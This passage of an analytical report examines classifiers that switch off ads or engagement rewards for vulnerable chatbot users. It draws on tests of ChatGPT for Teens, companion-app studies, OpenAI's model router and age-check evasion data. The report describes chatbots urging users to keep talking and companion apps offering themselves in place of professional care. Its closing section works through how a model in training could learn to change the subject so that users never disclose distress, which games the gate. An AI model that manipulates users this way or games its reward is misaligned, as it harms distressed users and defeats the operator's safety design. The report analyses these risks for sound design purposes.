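Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. That delay explains some of the missing alerts but not all, since testers had linked some accounts for longer.

Chance is another possible explanation. On the long-running account tested after the launch, two alerts followed 251 prompts that warranted a crisis resource, or about one in 125. If the short tests contained 240 such messages altogether, the same rate would give about a 15% chance of seeing no alerts. An account's history may well matter, but four alerts are too few to establish that. Either way, the first explicit disclosure would probably not trigger an alert to a parent.

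Common Sense Media also tested age prediction, using several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts about middle school, puberty and summer camp, and sometimes stated that they were 13. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged the stated age, but the system that controls the accounts did not move any of them to the teen version. An ad system that relied on a classifier separate from the language model could fail in the same way.

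In testing, ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay. But it agreed to talk all night, adding a note about sleep. When a tester said friends were worried about how much the tester used it, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me". Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts. It seems easier to switch off a clearly defined behavior, such as sexual roleplay, than a general tendency to encourage more conversation.

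Before the launch, nearly all of ChatGPT's replies to crisis prompts contained a follow-up question, but afterwards only 13% did. An operator might count such questions as engagement-seeking because they keep the user talking, but clinicians also use them to find out whether someone is safe. Common Sense Media found that the safety questions had mostly disappeared while offers to keep chatting remained, which is the reverse of what a good gate would do.

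### Simulated users in six products

Common Sense Media tested one product, while *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) compared six. Most of the researchers work at a Singapore government agency, and one is at the AI safety group FAR.AI. They wrote profiles of six people at risk, from a teenage boy to an elderly widow, each in two versions, one with suicidal thoughts and one with a suicide plan. A language model played these people in 960 20-turn conversations, and another model, GPT-5.4, judged the chatbots' replies.

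Character.AI appeared in three versions, as a friend, a bully and a therapist. The table shows how many conversations contained at least five instances of harmful behavior, such as validating hopelessness or discouraging contact with other people, and in how many the judge rated the chatbot as recognizing the risk.

| Product | Five or more harmful instances | Risk recognized |
| --- | --- | --- |
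| Character.AI and Replika | 77% to 93% | 44% to 58% |
| Grok 4.3 | 83% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 88% |

Among the general-purpose chatbots, recognizing risk was only weakly related to behaving harmfully. Grok recognized the risk in most conversations but still behaved badly. Claude recognized it less often than Gemini but caused less harm. A company could therefore build an accurate classifier and still fail its vulnerable users if the flag doesn't change what the product does. This supports the view that evaluators should judge the model's conduct.

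When the simulated user moved from suicidal thoughts to a plan, the companion apps offered themselves in place of professional care nearly 6 times per conversation, up from about 2. Crisis-referral coverage was 5.4% on the companion apps and 82.9% on the general-purpose chatbots. The companion apps' behavior would tend to keep people in the app, although Liao and colleagues can't tell whether it came from training, instructions or product design.

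The study measured what the chatbots wrote and not its effects, because the people in the conversations were simulated and couldn't recover or come to harm. Six experts approved the definitions of harmful behavior, but that doesn't show that the judge's verdicts on the conversations were right. GPT-5.4 also comes from the same company as GPT-5.5, which could have raised GPT-5.5's score. A modest bias could change the order of the two safest products, but it could hardly explain the gap between them and the companion apps.

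### Real conversations with companion apps

Studying real conversations avoids the problem of simulated users but makes fair comparison harder. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined about 47,000 turns with Character.AI, Replika and a research chatbot running on GPT-4.1. The study sorted users' messages into five categories, such as distress caused by outside events or a request for help, and chatbots' replies into seven, such as advice, validation or a follow-up question. It estimated how likely each kind of reply was after each kind of message using *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the reward that best explains observed behavior.

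GPT-4.1 tended to give distressed users advice, while Replika asked questions and offered warmth. Character.AI had no dominant style, probably because users talk to many different characters on it. In the GPT-4.1 data, 110 people returned weekly for four weeks, and the chatbot's responses changed over that time in ways a one-session test would miss. It asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions. When the distress came from within rather than from outside events, it also became more likely to set a boundary or refer the user elsewhere, and less likely to challenge what they said.

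The differences between products are less certain. Users chose which Character.AI and Replika transcripts to donate, while the GPT-4.1 conversations came from a controlled study with different people. A language model also labeled the replies and caught only about a third of those that pushed back, set a boundary or made a referral, so Chu and colleagues treat their figures for those replies as minimums.

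Their method finds a reward that would explain a chatbot's replies, but it can't show whether a company rewarded engagement in training. A chatbot might ask a lonely user many questions because its developer wanted longer conversations or thought questions were kind. Transcripts alone therefore can't show whether an operator has removed an engagement reward for vulnerable users.

### Whether the selling stopped

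Only Common Sense Media tested commercial behavior directly, and ads were a small part of its test. Testers found no ads on free accounts registered to 13-year-olds, as OpenAI promises. Because those accounts were registered with the users' ages, the test did not show whether age prediction would have stopped the ads. ChatGPT often recommended products to these accounts, with photos, prices and links to buy them. A 13-year-old may not see much difference between these recommendations and ads, even if no advertiser paid for the recommendations.

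Two other incidents came closer to a failed gate. Late in a conversation where a tester described hearing voices after four days without sleep, ChatGPT asked the tester to choose between two replies to help evaluate a new version. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, it asked for an App Store rating. Both requests served OpenAI's interests when the user needed help, though neither was an ad. The incidents suggest that OpenAI had not connected every such prompt to its crisis detection, but they don't show how common these interruptions are.

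An outside audit of the ad gate would be fairly simple. Testers could use free adult accounts to hold pairs of conversations that end with the same shopping request, with a disclosure such as an eviction notice in only one of each pair. A few disclosure conversations without ads would prove little, because ads appeared on only about 26% of commercial prompts in SE Ranking's July test, so roughly three in four conversations would have no ad even without a gate. Ten in a row without an ad would be more persuasive, since that would happen only about 5% of the time if the gate did nothing.

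With 200 pairs, testers might see 52 ads in the ordinary conversations and 10 in those with a disclosure, which would suggest that the gate had blocked about 80% of the ads. But some of the difference could arise because advertisers may not want to bid on a conversation about an eviction. OpenAI could settle the question by checking its records for ads that were ready to appear until the gate removed them.

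## What happens to users near the threshold

An audit that compares an eviction notice with an ordinary shopping request tests a gate on clear cases. Many real conversations are less clear and score close to the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a user who scores 0.51 sees no ads, while one who scores 0.49 stays in the ad auction, where the system matches ads to what that user has just disclosed. The two scores may differ only because the users phrased one sentence differently.

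Treating users just above and just below the threshold differently doesn't have to do much harm, even though it looks arbitrary. At a well-placed threshold, the expected costs of a false alarm and a miss are equal, so showing the ad and removing it are about equally good. If users just below the threshold suffer serious harm, it is too high. For example, a user with a 49% chance of being vulnerable falls just below a 50% threshold. With the earlier costs of one cent for a lost ad and $5 for a miss, showing that user an ad has an expected cost of $2.45, while removing it costs about half a cent. Lowering the threshold would help that user more than making the switch gradual.

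### Exposure before the flag

Scores also change during a conversation. In the earlier example, the classifier raised the flag after the third message, which mentioned an eviction notice. Ads could already have appeared below the first two answers.

Some of this delay is unavoidable because a classifier can't use what the user hasn't said yet, but a system can also be slow to react to what the user has said. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran three OpenAI models through 14 scripted conversations and scored 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. On recognizing a crisis, GPT-4o averaged 8.41 and the newer GPT-5-mini 9.20. The gap was far wider in the early turns of a conversation with a minor who disclosed self-harm, where GPT-4o scored 3.6 and GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. An automated tool produced the scores, and they rate the models' replies rather than directly measuring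 a classifier that flags users. Still, an operator that tests its classifier only on complete conversations could overlook slow reactions in the early turns.

Gambling companies face a longer version of this delay. According to GambleAware's *Remote gambling research* (2017), an operator can calculate a customer's risk score from one week of transactions, but the score takes three to six months to become strongly predictive. The research therefore also identified 39 "daily triggers", signs of harmful behavior in the moment that allow a company to step in almost immediately. A chatbot operator could similarly raise the flag as soon as a user explicitly discloses a vulnerability, and use a slower score for weaker signs.

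Signs can also build up over several conversations. OpenAI addresses this with safety summaries, short factual notes that it keeps for a limited time. In tests where the danger became clear only across conversations, the summaries and related training improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI uses the notes only for serious safety concerns, so they presumably don't affect ads.

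An operator could avoid much of the early exposure by showing no ads until the user has sent a few messages. It would then lose the ad revenue from short conversations, including many simple shopping questions.

### Flicker

Suppose a user's scores after eight successive messages are 0.42, 0.53, 0.47, 0.55, 0.38, 0.51, 0.33 and 0.27. With a single threshold at 0.5, the ads switch off and come back three times. This *flicker* leaves gaps in the protection of someone who may be distressed throughout the conversation. If the flag also changes the chatbot's manner, that will switch back and forth too.

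The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, using one threshold to switch something off and a lower one to switch it back on. Thermostats work the same way to keep a heater from turning on and off every minute. If the ads switch off at 0.5 and return only below 0.3, this user stops seeing them after the second message and sees them again after the eighth.

Hysteresis makes false alarms last longer. A user whose score reaches 0.5 once and then settles at 0.35 would never see the ads return, so the operator might add a time limit. Hysteresis can also result in different treatment for two users who both score 0.4, if only one of them reached 0.5 earlier. That seems reasonable, since a recent disclosure is still relevant after the subject changes.

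Averaging recent scores would also reduce flicker, but it would add more delay. If a user scores 0.1 twice and then 0.9 after writing that their mother has died, the average is 0.37 and the ads stay on, whereas hysteresis switches them off immediately.

### A gradual switch

An operator could remove the threshold instead of moving it. In the design below, the commercial goal keeps its full weight up to a score of 0.3, then loses weight steadily until it reaches zero at 0.7.

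| Score | Weight with a hard switch at 0.5 | Weight with a gradual switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.49 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 0.51 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

A weight of 0.25 could mean showing a quarter as many ads. In a training reward, the weight would multiply the part that comes from engagement.

The users at 0.49 and 0.51 now get nearly the same treatment, but the user at 0.60 sees some ads that a hard switch would have removed. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harm grows with exposure. Let $p$ be the probability that the user is vulnerable, $w$ the weight, and $V$ and $H$ the value to an ordinary user and the harm to a vulnerable one, as before. If harm is proportional to the number of ads, the expected benefit is

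$$w\,[(1-p)V - pH]$$

This is linear in $w$, so the best weight is always 0 or 1, and a hard switch at the right threshold is better than any gradual one.

A gradual switch makes sense if harm grows faster than exposure, for instance because a user can easily ignore one loan ad but not ten. If harm grows with the square of the weight, the best weight is $(1-p)V/(2pH)$, up to a maximum of 1. When $H$ is 500 times $V$, the best weight is already about 0.1 for a user with a 1% chance of being vulnerable. Lowering the weight gradually between probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 would therefore start much too late for ads this harmful.

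Gradual designs are also harder to explain and check. An operator with a hard switch can promise that flagged conversations carry no ads, and a single ad breaks that promise. With a gradual switch, no single ad is a violation. If ads normally appear in 26% of shopping conversations, an auditor checking whether the weight was 0.5 or 0.75 would have to distinguish an ad rate of 13% from 19.5%. That would take a few hundred conversations with the same score, and outsiders can't see the scores.

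A few clear steps are probably a better compromise. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) describes two thresholds that Facebook has used for comments that may incite violence. Facebook hides a comment above the lower threshold and deletes it above the higher one. GambleAware suggests similar steps for gamblers, from monitoring to a message, then a limit and finally a frozen account. An ad system could remove ads for loans and credit cards at a low score and all other ads at a higher one, and an auditor could test each step separately.

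### Whether the off state is safe

When a flag changes the chatbot's manner, the more cautious chatbot may be worse for the person the flag is supposed to protect.

In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) tested how an open-source model, OLMo-2-32b, responded as a user disclosed more risk factors for suicide. They wrote statements covering seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt, and arranged them in random order for five fictional clients. Forty-three American therapists and trainees played the clients in their own words, one risk factor per message, and rated each of the 829 replies on whether it recognized the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the user to seek help, named a specific resource and invited the user to keep talking about the problem.

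Nearly all the replies showed empathy, but only 14% invited further discussion, and such invitations became rarer as conversations went on. For a message about past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8% by the seventh turn, about a sixth of what it was on the first. Yet the odds that a reply acknowledged the risk rose by 62% every two turns. Judd and colleagues consider this combination a hazard because people may take it as rejection, and because suicide prevention research generally favors talking about the subject directly.

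The design can't show that the disclosures caused the withdrawal. Every message added both a turn and a risk factor, and the study had no harmless seven-turn conversations for comparison, so OLMo may invite less discussion late in any conversation. The study also covered one model and five sequences. The therapists were not in crisis, so it didn't measure the effect on users.

The result still matters for gates because an engagement-seeking chatbot would also invite the user to keep talking. An operator that suppresses such invitations in flagged conversations could make this withdrawal worse. ChatGPT for Teens may already have done something similar, because few of its replies to crisis prompts still contained a follow-up question after the launch.

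A later study, *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026), looked at outright refusal. It gave eight models about 3,200 social-media posts related to suicidal thoughts or self-harm, drawn from three collections. Each model saw each post in four ways: alone, with labels describing what the post expressed, with a response protocol that clinicians had helped write, and with both. A separate model judged whether each reply refused to engage and whether it contained any of 29 faults, such as ignoring the disclosure or giving false information.

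When the models were given only the post, Phi-4-mini failed to engage with 21% to 28% of posts and Llama-3.1-8B with 9.5% to 19%, while most of the others rarely refused. Faulty replies were much more common, at 18% to 64% on the largest collection, from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts.

The labels made the models more willing to engage, but not safer. On the Reddit posts, Llama's refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, while its share of faulty replies rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Four of the eight models got significantly worse on these posts and none got significantly better. Even without labels, the protocol significantly reduced faults in 22 of 24 comparisons. It also reduced refusals in the models that refused most. With both the labels and the protocol, the share of faulty replies on Reddit posts fell to between 1.9% and 3.3%.

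Goel and colleagues also found that, in two models, the mechanism that leads them to refuse harmful requests contributed to their refusing people who disclosed distress. Suppressing it reduced refusals but usually increased the share of faulty replies.

The labels resemble a flag that an operator passes to its model without saying what to do about it. On this evidence, passing such a flag could do more harm than good. Most of the protocol's benefit appeared without the labels, which suggests giving the model the guidance in every conversation instead of only after a flag. But the study used only single posts about suicide or self-harm, so it can't show whether the protocol would make ordinary conversations worse. The protocol and the list of faults may also reward some of the same things.

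### When OpenAI switched users to another model

OpenAI tried a hard switch of this kind in September 2025. On September 2, it announced that it would soon send some conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Later that month, users noticed that ChatGPT was answering some of their messages with a model they hadn't chosen. Many were paying for access to GPT-4o because they preferred its warmth.

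In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, Nield reports that users complained ChatGPT switched models without telling them and that they couldn't turn this off. One user called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater", and Nield compared the experience to watching television with the parental controls locked. According to The Decoder, one user's technical review found that even harmless emotional or personal prompts often triggered the switch, as did questions about the chatbot's persona.

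Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that OpenAI was testing a safety router for "sensitive and emotional topics" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). He said that it worked message by message, that each switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked. The reply confirmed some of the complaints. "Sensitive and emotional topics" covers far more than acute distress, and heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that it wasn't clear how sensitive a topic had to be. Switching message by message can also move users back and forth between models within a conversation, and users weren't told of a switch unless they asked.

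The replacement was probably safer for people in real danger. In October, OpenAI reported that clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer for emotional reliance. But some vulnerable users felt the switch as a loss. In *GPT 5 and 5 instant guardrails, censorships and re-routings*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user wrote that the chatbot had twice saved their life but now kept giving them the numbers of helplines they had already tried and found cold. One account can't show how common this was, but it describes the kind of withdrawal that worries Judd and colleagues.

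Users often said that newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman found almost identical empathy scores for GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, at 8.73 and 8.83. GPT-5-mini scored lower on avoiding unsafe advice, at 9.28 against 9.70. They tested the models separately, without OpenAI's router, so their scores can't measure how users experience a change of voice mid-conversation.

Users stayed angry about the router for months. OpenAI's Reddit Q&A about GPT-5.1 drew more than 1,200 comments, and the router was the biggest complaint, according to The Decoder. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) quotes a Reddit user who said the updates were "blocking conversations I've had safely for months". Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, analyzed 61,846 posts from the #keep4o campaign to preserve GPT-4o and found that the discussion went well beyond access to the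 model, covering changes in its behavior and how OpenAI managed it. These posts come from people who had joined a protest, so they don't show what share of ChatGPT's users minded the router.

OpenAI soon changed the design so that sensitive parts of conversations with non-reasoning models would go to GPT-5 Instant, which answers faster, as its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) explains. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that in mid-October Altman promised an optional version of ChatGPT with a personality closer to GPT-4o's. Gizmodo's *OpenAI defaults free users to cheapest model to cut back on costs* reports that by December OpenAI had stopped sending sensitive queries to a reasoning model, partly because it considered the new GPT-5.2 Instant better able to handle them.

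Improving the ordinary model protects the users a router misses and leaves no threshold for anyone to fall just short of. This is a good argument for protecting everyone through how the chatbot talks to them, but it doesn't apply to ads, because training a better model can't make a loan ad safe for someone in debt.

### Measuring a gate's effect at the threshold

The arbitrary line between 0.49 and 0.51 has one benefit. Because users just above and just below it are so similar, any sudden difference in what happens to them afterwards is probably due to the gate. Economists call this comparison a *regression discontinuity* design. In practice the gate may fail for some users above the threshold, and other rules may remove ads for some below it, so the researcher divides one jump by another:

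$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{change in the outcome at the threshold}}{\text{change in the share of users without ads at the threshold}}$$

Suppose 2.0% of users just below the threshold take out a high-cost loan within a month, compared with 1.4% of those just above. If 10% of users just below and 90% of those just above have their ads removed, then removing ads changes the share who take out a loan by $-0.6/0.8 = -0.75$ percentage points.

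The method works only if nothing else changes at the same score. An operator that used one threshold for both removing ads and showing a helpline couldn't tell which helped. The result also applies only to users near the threshold, and someone who scores 0.95 might benefit much more. A gradual switch has no jump to measure, which is another disadvantage of that design.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used this method on 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022. Users just below the threshold for deletion averaged 0.23 further hidden or deleted comments in the next week. For people with no recent violations, having a comment deleted reduced that number by about 0.12, or half. They also posted less at first. After three weeks that effect was no longer statistically significant, but the reduction in rule-breaking persisted. Hiding a comment had no clear effect. *Effects of algorithmic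 flagging on fairness* (2020) applied the same idea to Wikipedia, where software flags suspicious edits above certain scores.

The closest study of vulnerable people is of a program that gives them extra help. Since 2017 the US Veterans Health Administration has used an algorithm to find the 0.1% of its patients at highest risk of suicide, so that clinicians can contact them and review their care. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) compared these patients with those in the next 0.2%, and both groups with similar patients from before the program. It used whole groups instead of only the people closest to the cutoff, so it wasn't a true regression discontinuity. The program was associated with a 5% reduction in the probability of a documented suicide attempt within six months.

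The comparison groups were essential because people tend to enter the top group at an especially bad time, and many return to lower risk without help. If an operator only checked whether flagged users were better off a month later, almost any gate would look effective.

*The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) followed more patients for up to two years and found no association between the program and deaths from suicide. The first-year estimate was compatible with anything from a 6% lower risk to a 67% higher risk. Detecting a 10% difference would have required about 1.4 million patients. A study of an ad gate would do better to measure a more common outcome, such as loan applications or complaints.

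Nobody seems to have published a comparison of users just above and just below the threshold for a classifier that switches off ads or engagement goals. Only the operator has the scores, and it would also have to find out what happened to users after they left the chat. It could get cleaner results by randomly choosing whether to show ads to users within a narrow band around the threshold. Such experiments are hard to justify when they expose people to serious harm, but near a well-placed threshold the operator has little reason to prefer showing ads or withholding them.

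## How users avoid or trigger the flag

Comparing users just above and just below a threshold works only if users can't choose which side they fall on, and with some flags they have good reason to try. A teenager may want adult features, and an adult may not want a chatbot to treat one gloomy remark as an illness. Someone in distress may stay silent for fear that the company will alert a parent or the police, a concern Mason Marks raised about Facebook's suicide detection.

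Other users may want a flag, since OpenAI shows no ads in sensitive conversations or to suspected minors.

### Strategic classification

Computer scientists call this problem *strategic classification*, after *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). In the paper's first example, a school might choose students by how many books their parents own, because that number tends to predict how well children do at school. But once parents know this, they can fill an attic with unread books, and the number no longer predicts much.

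In the paper's model, an operator publishes a classifier, and each person then decides whether to change what the classifier examines. Changing it from $x$ to $y$ has a cost $c(x,y)$, and escaping an unwanted decision has a benefit $B$. The person makes the change only if

$$c(x,y) < B$$

The operator's aim is still to classify people as they were before the change.

In the earlier made-up product with 200 vulnerable users, the gate might switch off a feature they like when their score passes 0.60. Each user will spend up to ten minutes on careful rewording to keep the feature, and each minute lowers their score by 0.01. A user who scores 0.64 spends four minutes and keeps the feature, while one who scores 0.80 would need 20 minutes and so accepts the flag. The gate now misses every vulnerable user who originally scored between 0.60 and 0.70. If they make up 60 of the 160 it used to catch,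 sensitivity falls from 80% to 50%.

Wrongly flagged users will also reword their messages. If they do so at the same rate, false alarms fall from 490 to about 306, and about a quarter of all flags are still correct. An operator that tracks only the share of correct flags won't notice the 60 new misses. It is more likely to notice an unusual cluster of scores just below 0.60, since people stop rewording once they avoid the flag.

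The operator could respond by lowering the threshold to 0.50. Vulnerable users who score above 0.60 would then need more than ten minutes to avoid the flag, so they would stop trying. Ordinary users who score between 0.50 and 0.60 could still avoid it by rewording. This would restore the original results exactly if all of those ordinary users reworded, but many won't know the rule or won't bother, and they will become false alarms.

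Hardt and colleagues prove that an operator can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple structure like this one. For general costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), which covers a broader class of predictions that change what they predict, also treats finding the best rule as intractable. But an operator can improve on an ordinary classifier without finding the best rule. In a test on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, a classifier designed to account for gaming beat a standard one even when there was little gaming and the estimated costs were partly wrong.

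The spam example also shows that a signal is more reliable when people can't hide it without giving up what they want. A spammer needs the link to malware for the message to work. Similarly, a tenant can't get advice about an eviction without mentioning it. Someone who just wants a companion chatbot to stay affectionate gives up much less by hiding their loneliness.

Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy a robust solution, because information leaks and people can learn a rule from its results. A rule is easier to learn if it removes a feature, which users notice at once, than if it removes ads, because a missing ad reveals little when most conversations have no ad anyway.

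### Restricted tags on Instagram

When Instagram restricted tags used to share content promoting eating disorders, users adopted variant spellings. Stevie Chancellor and colleagues found that content under the variants discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than content from the larger community of people with eating disorders, according to Georgia Tech's summary, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016).

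The comparison doesn't establish the headline's claim that banning words "makes it worse", because the people who moved to the variants may already have been the most unwell. That would still weaken the case for a gate, since the users it misses would suffer more than the average vulnerable user. If the 60 evaders in the example suffer twice the usual harm, a ban beats the gate once $H$ is about 59 times $V$, instead of 233 times.

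Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) studied more than two million Instagram posts and found that variant spellings in this community became more frequent over time. They note that distinctive language also helps a community build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders. People may therefore keep using coded language for reasons unrelated to the filter, so its frequency is a poor measure of how many people are trying to evade detection.

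Altered spellings should work much less well against a language model that reads the whole conversation than against a list of banned tags. Chatbot conversations are also private, so users can't learn a code from each other there, though they can elsewhere.

### Age checks in the UK

Under a ban, users have no flag to evade, but they can still switch to another product. Since July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required services that allow pornography and certain other harmful content to use strict age checks. *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), by the regulator Ofcom, estimates that traffic fell sharply at pornography sites that introduced checks, while 10 of 17 sites without them gained visitors.

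Ofcom also tracked the devices of children aged 8 to 14. In a month, 8% of them visited a pornography site, and half of those children visited only sites with age checks. Across all sites, 87% of visits lasted less than 30 seconds. The checks seem to keep many children out of the sites that have them, but do less to keep children away from pornography altogether. A strict check on one chatbot could similarly lead users to switch to a companion app without one.

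Survey estimates of how many children get past the checks vary widely. The first three rows below come from BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a government-commissioned survey of 2,299 children aged 11 to 17. The last row comes from Ofcom and covers ages 13 to 17.

| What children said they had done | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Chosen a service because it had no age check or an easy one | 53% |
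| Got around any check, including a tick box | 39% |
| Got around a check by changing their apparent location | 10% |
| Got around a strict check in the past year | 5% |

Most of the gap between 39% and 5% probably exists because the two surveys used different definitions of a check. Giving a false date of birth was the most common way of pretending to be old enough, and it takes almost no effort. Both surveys rely on what children admit, so the true figures may be higher.

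Whether people try to get around a check also depends on how hard they expect it to be. The nonprofit Internet Matters found that people often see age checks as easy to get around, according to Biometric Update's *Opinions on UK Online Safety Act emphasize importance of enforcement*. In the BMG survey, at least half of the children who had got past a check learned how from friends.

Some people who avoid a check are not the people it is meant to stop. In an Ofcom survey of people aged 16 and over who use online pornography, 96% of those who refused to prove their age or had ways around the checks cited concerns about personal data.

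Use of virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a person's location and browsing, is also hard to interpret. Ofcom estimates that daily users of VPN apps in the UK rose from 1.2 million before the age checks to 2.2 million, but the data don't show how many are children. The government dropped a plan to restrict VPNs after its own research found that children use them for privacy, not to avoid age checks (Stan, 2026, *The UK drops its VPN restrictions plan*). In the BMG survey, privacy was the most common reason, given by 30% of the children who had used a VPN, but 22% said they used one to reach age-restricted services.

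A company can easily underestimate evasion, as dating apps show. In December 2025, 12% of 15- to 17-year-olds online visited at least one of the three most popular apps, the same share as in May, before the new duties began. Yet of the users who had completed an age check, the dating services Ofcom examined went on to identify fewer than 0.04% as under 18. The visits suggest that the services rarely detected the teenagers who got in, although the low figure could also mean that the checks worked. The samples were small, and the services have since begun to tighten their checks.

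### How much evasion matters for different gates

The incentives differ greatly with what the flag does:

| Effect of the flag | Reason to avoid it | Reason to fake it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removes ads | Almost none | Fewer ads |
| Makes a companion chatbot less affectionate | Strong for someone attached to it | Almost none |
| Moves the account to a teen version | Strong for teenagers who want adult features | No ads, but fewer features |
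| Limits or freezes gambling | Strong for someone who wants to keep betting | Almost none |
| Alerts a parent or the police | Strong for someone who fears the consequences | Very little |

Gambling and companion gates are especially difficult because the most vulnerable users may also be the most determined to evade them. In the earlier example, every user thought the feature was worth ten minutes of effort. If a dependent user would spend an hour, even one with the maximum score of 1.0 would reword their messages to get below a threshold of 0.50. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch them would also flag many ordinary users.

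The advertiser is the party most likely to try to get around a gate on ads. A lender may want to reach people in financial trouble, who have little reason to want its ad. OpenAI prohibits advertisers from trying to circumvent its policies or enforcement.

Nobody seems to have published figures on how many people pretend to be vulnerable to avoid ads, but doing so probably isn't worth the effort. OpenAI judges each conversation separately, so a user would have to invent a hardship every time, and the chatbot might respond to the hardship instead of the question. Users who dislike ads can already choose the free version without ads, if they accept its limits.

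The cost to the operator would also be small. If one in 20 users avoided all ads this way, and those users were worth as much to advertisers as the rest, OpenAI would lose about $50 million of the $1 billion a year its ads were bringing in by August. The greater danger is that an operator might respond by requiring stronger evidence of vulnerability, which would mean showing ads to more users who are grieving or in debt.

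### Defenses and their costs

Scoring the whole conversation makes evasion harder, because rewording one message is no longer enough. It also gives the classifier more chances to misclassify an ordinary remark and requires analyzing more private text.

OpenAI's ad policy does not exempt fiction, which closes another gap at low cost when the flag only removes ads. Suppose 1,000 users describe an eviction "for a story" and 20 of them really face one. With the earlier costs of one cent for a lost ad and $5 for a miss, removing the ads from all 1,000 conversations prevents $100 of harm and loses $9.80 worth of ads from the other 980 users. The same rule would burden novelists much more if the flag restricted what the chatbot could write.

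Using signals over time helps with age checks. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) argues that circumvention limits how well any age check can work. A one-time check can't detect a later change of user. The paper considers continuous age inference, which keeps estimating a user's age from their behavior, to be the only approach that might detect such a change.

But continuous inference can miss many children too. Ofcom compared its estimates of how many children use four social media services with the number of users those services were protecting as children. In some cases the services' figures were consistently lower. Part of the difference may come from people who use the services without logging in, but Ofcom thinks some services may have missed a significant proportion of children. Inference also takes time, during which a child may go unprotected.

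Profiling also reduces users' privacy, because the operator has to keep analyzing what everyone does. The UK's data-protection regulator accepts it as a way to find children under 13 who have slipped through a robust age check, but not as a substitute for one. The company must be able to show that the profiling is necessary, proportionate and effective.

Ofcom also recommends a *challenge age*, which is close to the lower threshold in the example. If a service estimates age from a face, anyone who appears younger than a set age above 18 has to pass a second check. The challenge age is mainly meant to catch estimation errors near the age limit, but it also means that a 17-year-old has to look considerably older to avoid the second check. It burdens young adults, who may have to hand over an identity document that could later leak. A breach at a contractor for the chat service Discord may have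 exposed the government ID photos of about 70,000 users, which the contractor had used to review age appeals.

An operator can also give people less reason to evade the flag. Chancellor suggested that Instagram leave the tags searchable, add links to organizations that can help, and show recovery-related terms in the search box. Claude's helpline banner follows the same principle, because users can dismiss it and carry on.

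Threats are a riskier approach. Among children who had got past an age check, 44% said harder checks would make them less likely to do it again, 40% said the same of a permanent account ban, and 39% of a notice to their parents. Telling parents might discourage a 14-year-old from lying about their age, but if the child expects that mentioning self-harm will alert their parents, they have a reason not to mention it.

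## Whether a model in training learns to work around the switch

A chatbot can also keep a classifier from raising a flag by steering the conversation away from grief or debt before the user mentions them. An ad gate gives the chatbot no direct reason to do this as long as the ad system plays no part in its training. The risk arises when the gate switches off part of the training reward.

Suppose a model earns 1 point for each turn of a ten-turn conversation, and the switch cuts this to 0 once the classifier flags the user. The user is distressed but hasn't said so. If the model invites the user to talk about it, the classifier flags the user after the third turn and the model earns 3 points. If the model changes the subject, the classifier never flags the user and the model earns 10. Training reinforces the behavior that earns more, so over many such conversations the model learns to change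 the subject, even if it has no information about the classifier.

The operator meant to stop rewarding the model for holding on to distressed users, but instead rewarded it for keeping them from disclosing their distress. Without the switch, both replies would have earned 10 points. The switch might appear to be working, because fewer conversations would contain signs of distress. A gradual switch has the same problem, since any rise in the classifier's score reduces the model's reward.

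The strength of this incentive depends on the rest of the reward and on how far ahead training counts rewards. If the helpfulness part gives the inviting reply 8 points more than the evasive one, the inviting reply scores higher, 11 to 10. If the reward for each reply depends only on that reply, the model can't learn that a kind question in turn two lowered its later reward by 7 points.

### Paying the model when the flag goes up

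The operator can remove the motive by giving the model a fixed payment at the moment of the flag:

| Payment at the flag | Total if it invites the user to talk | Total if it changes the subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 10 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 12 | 10 |

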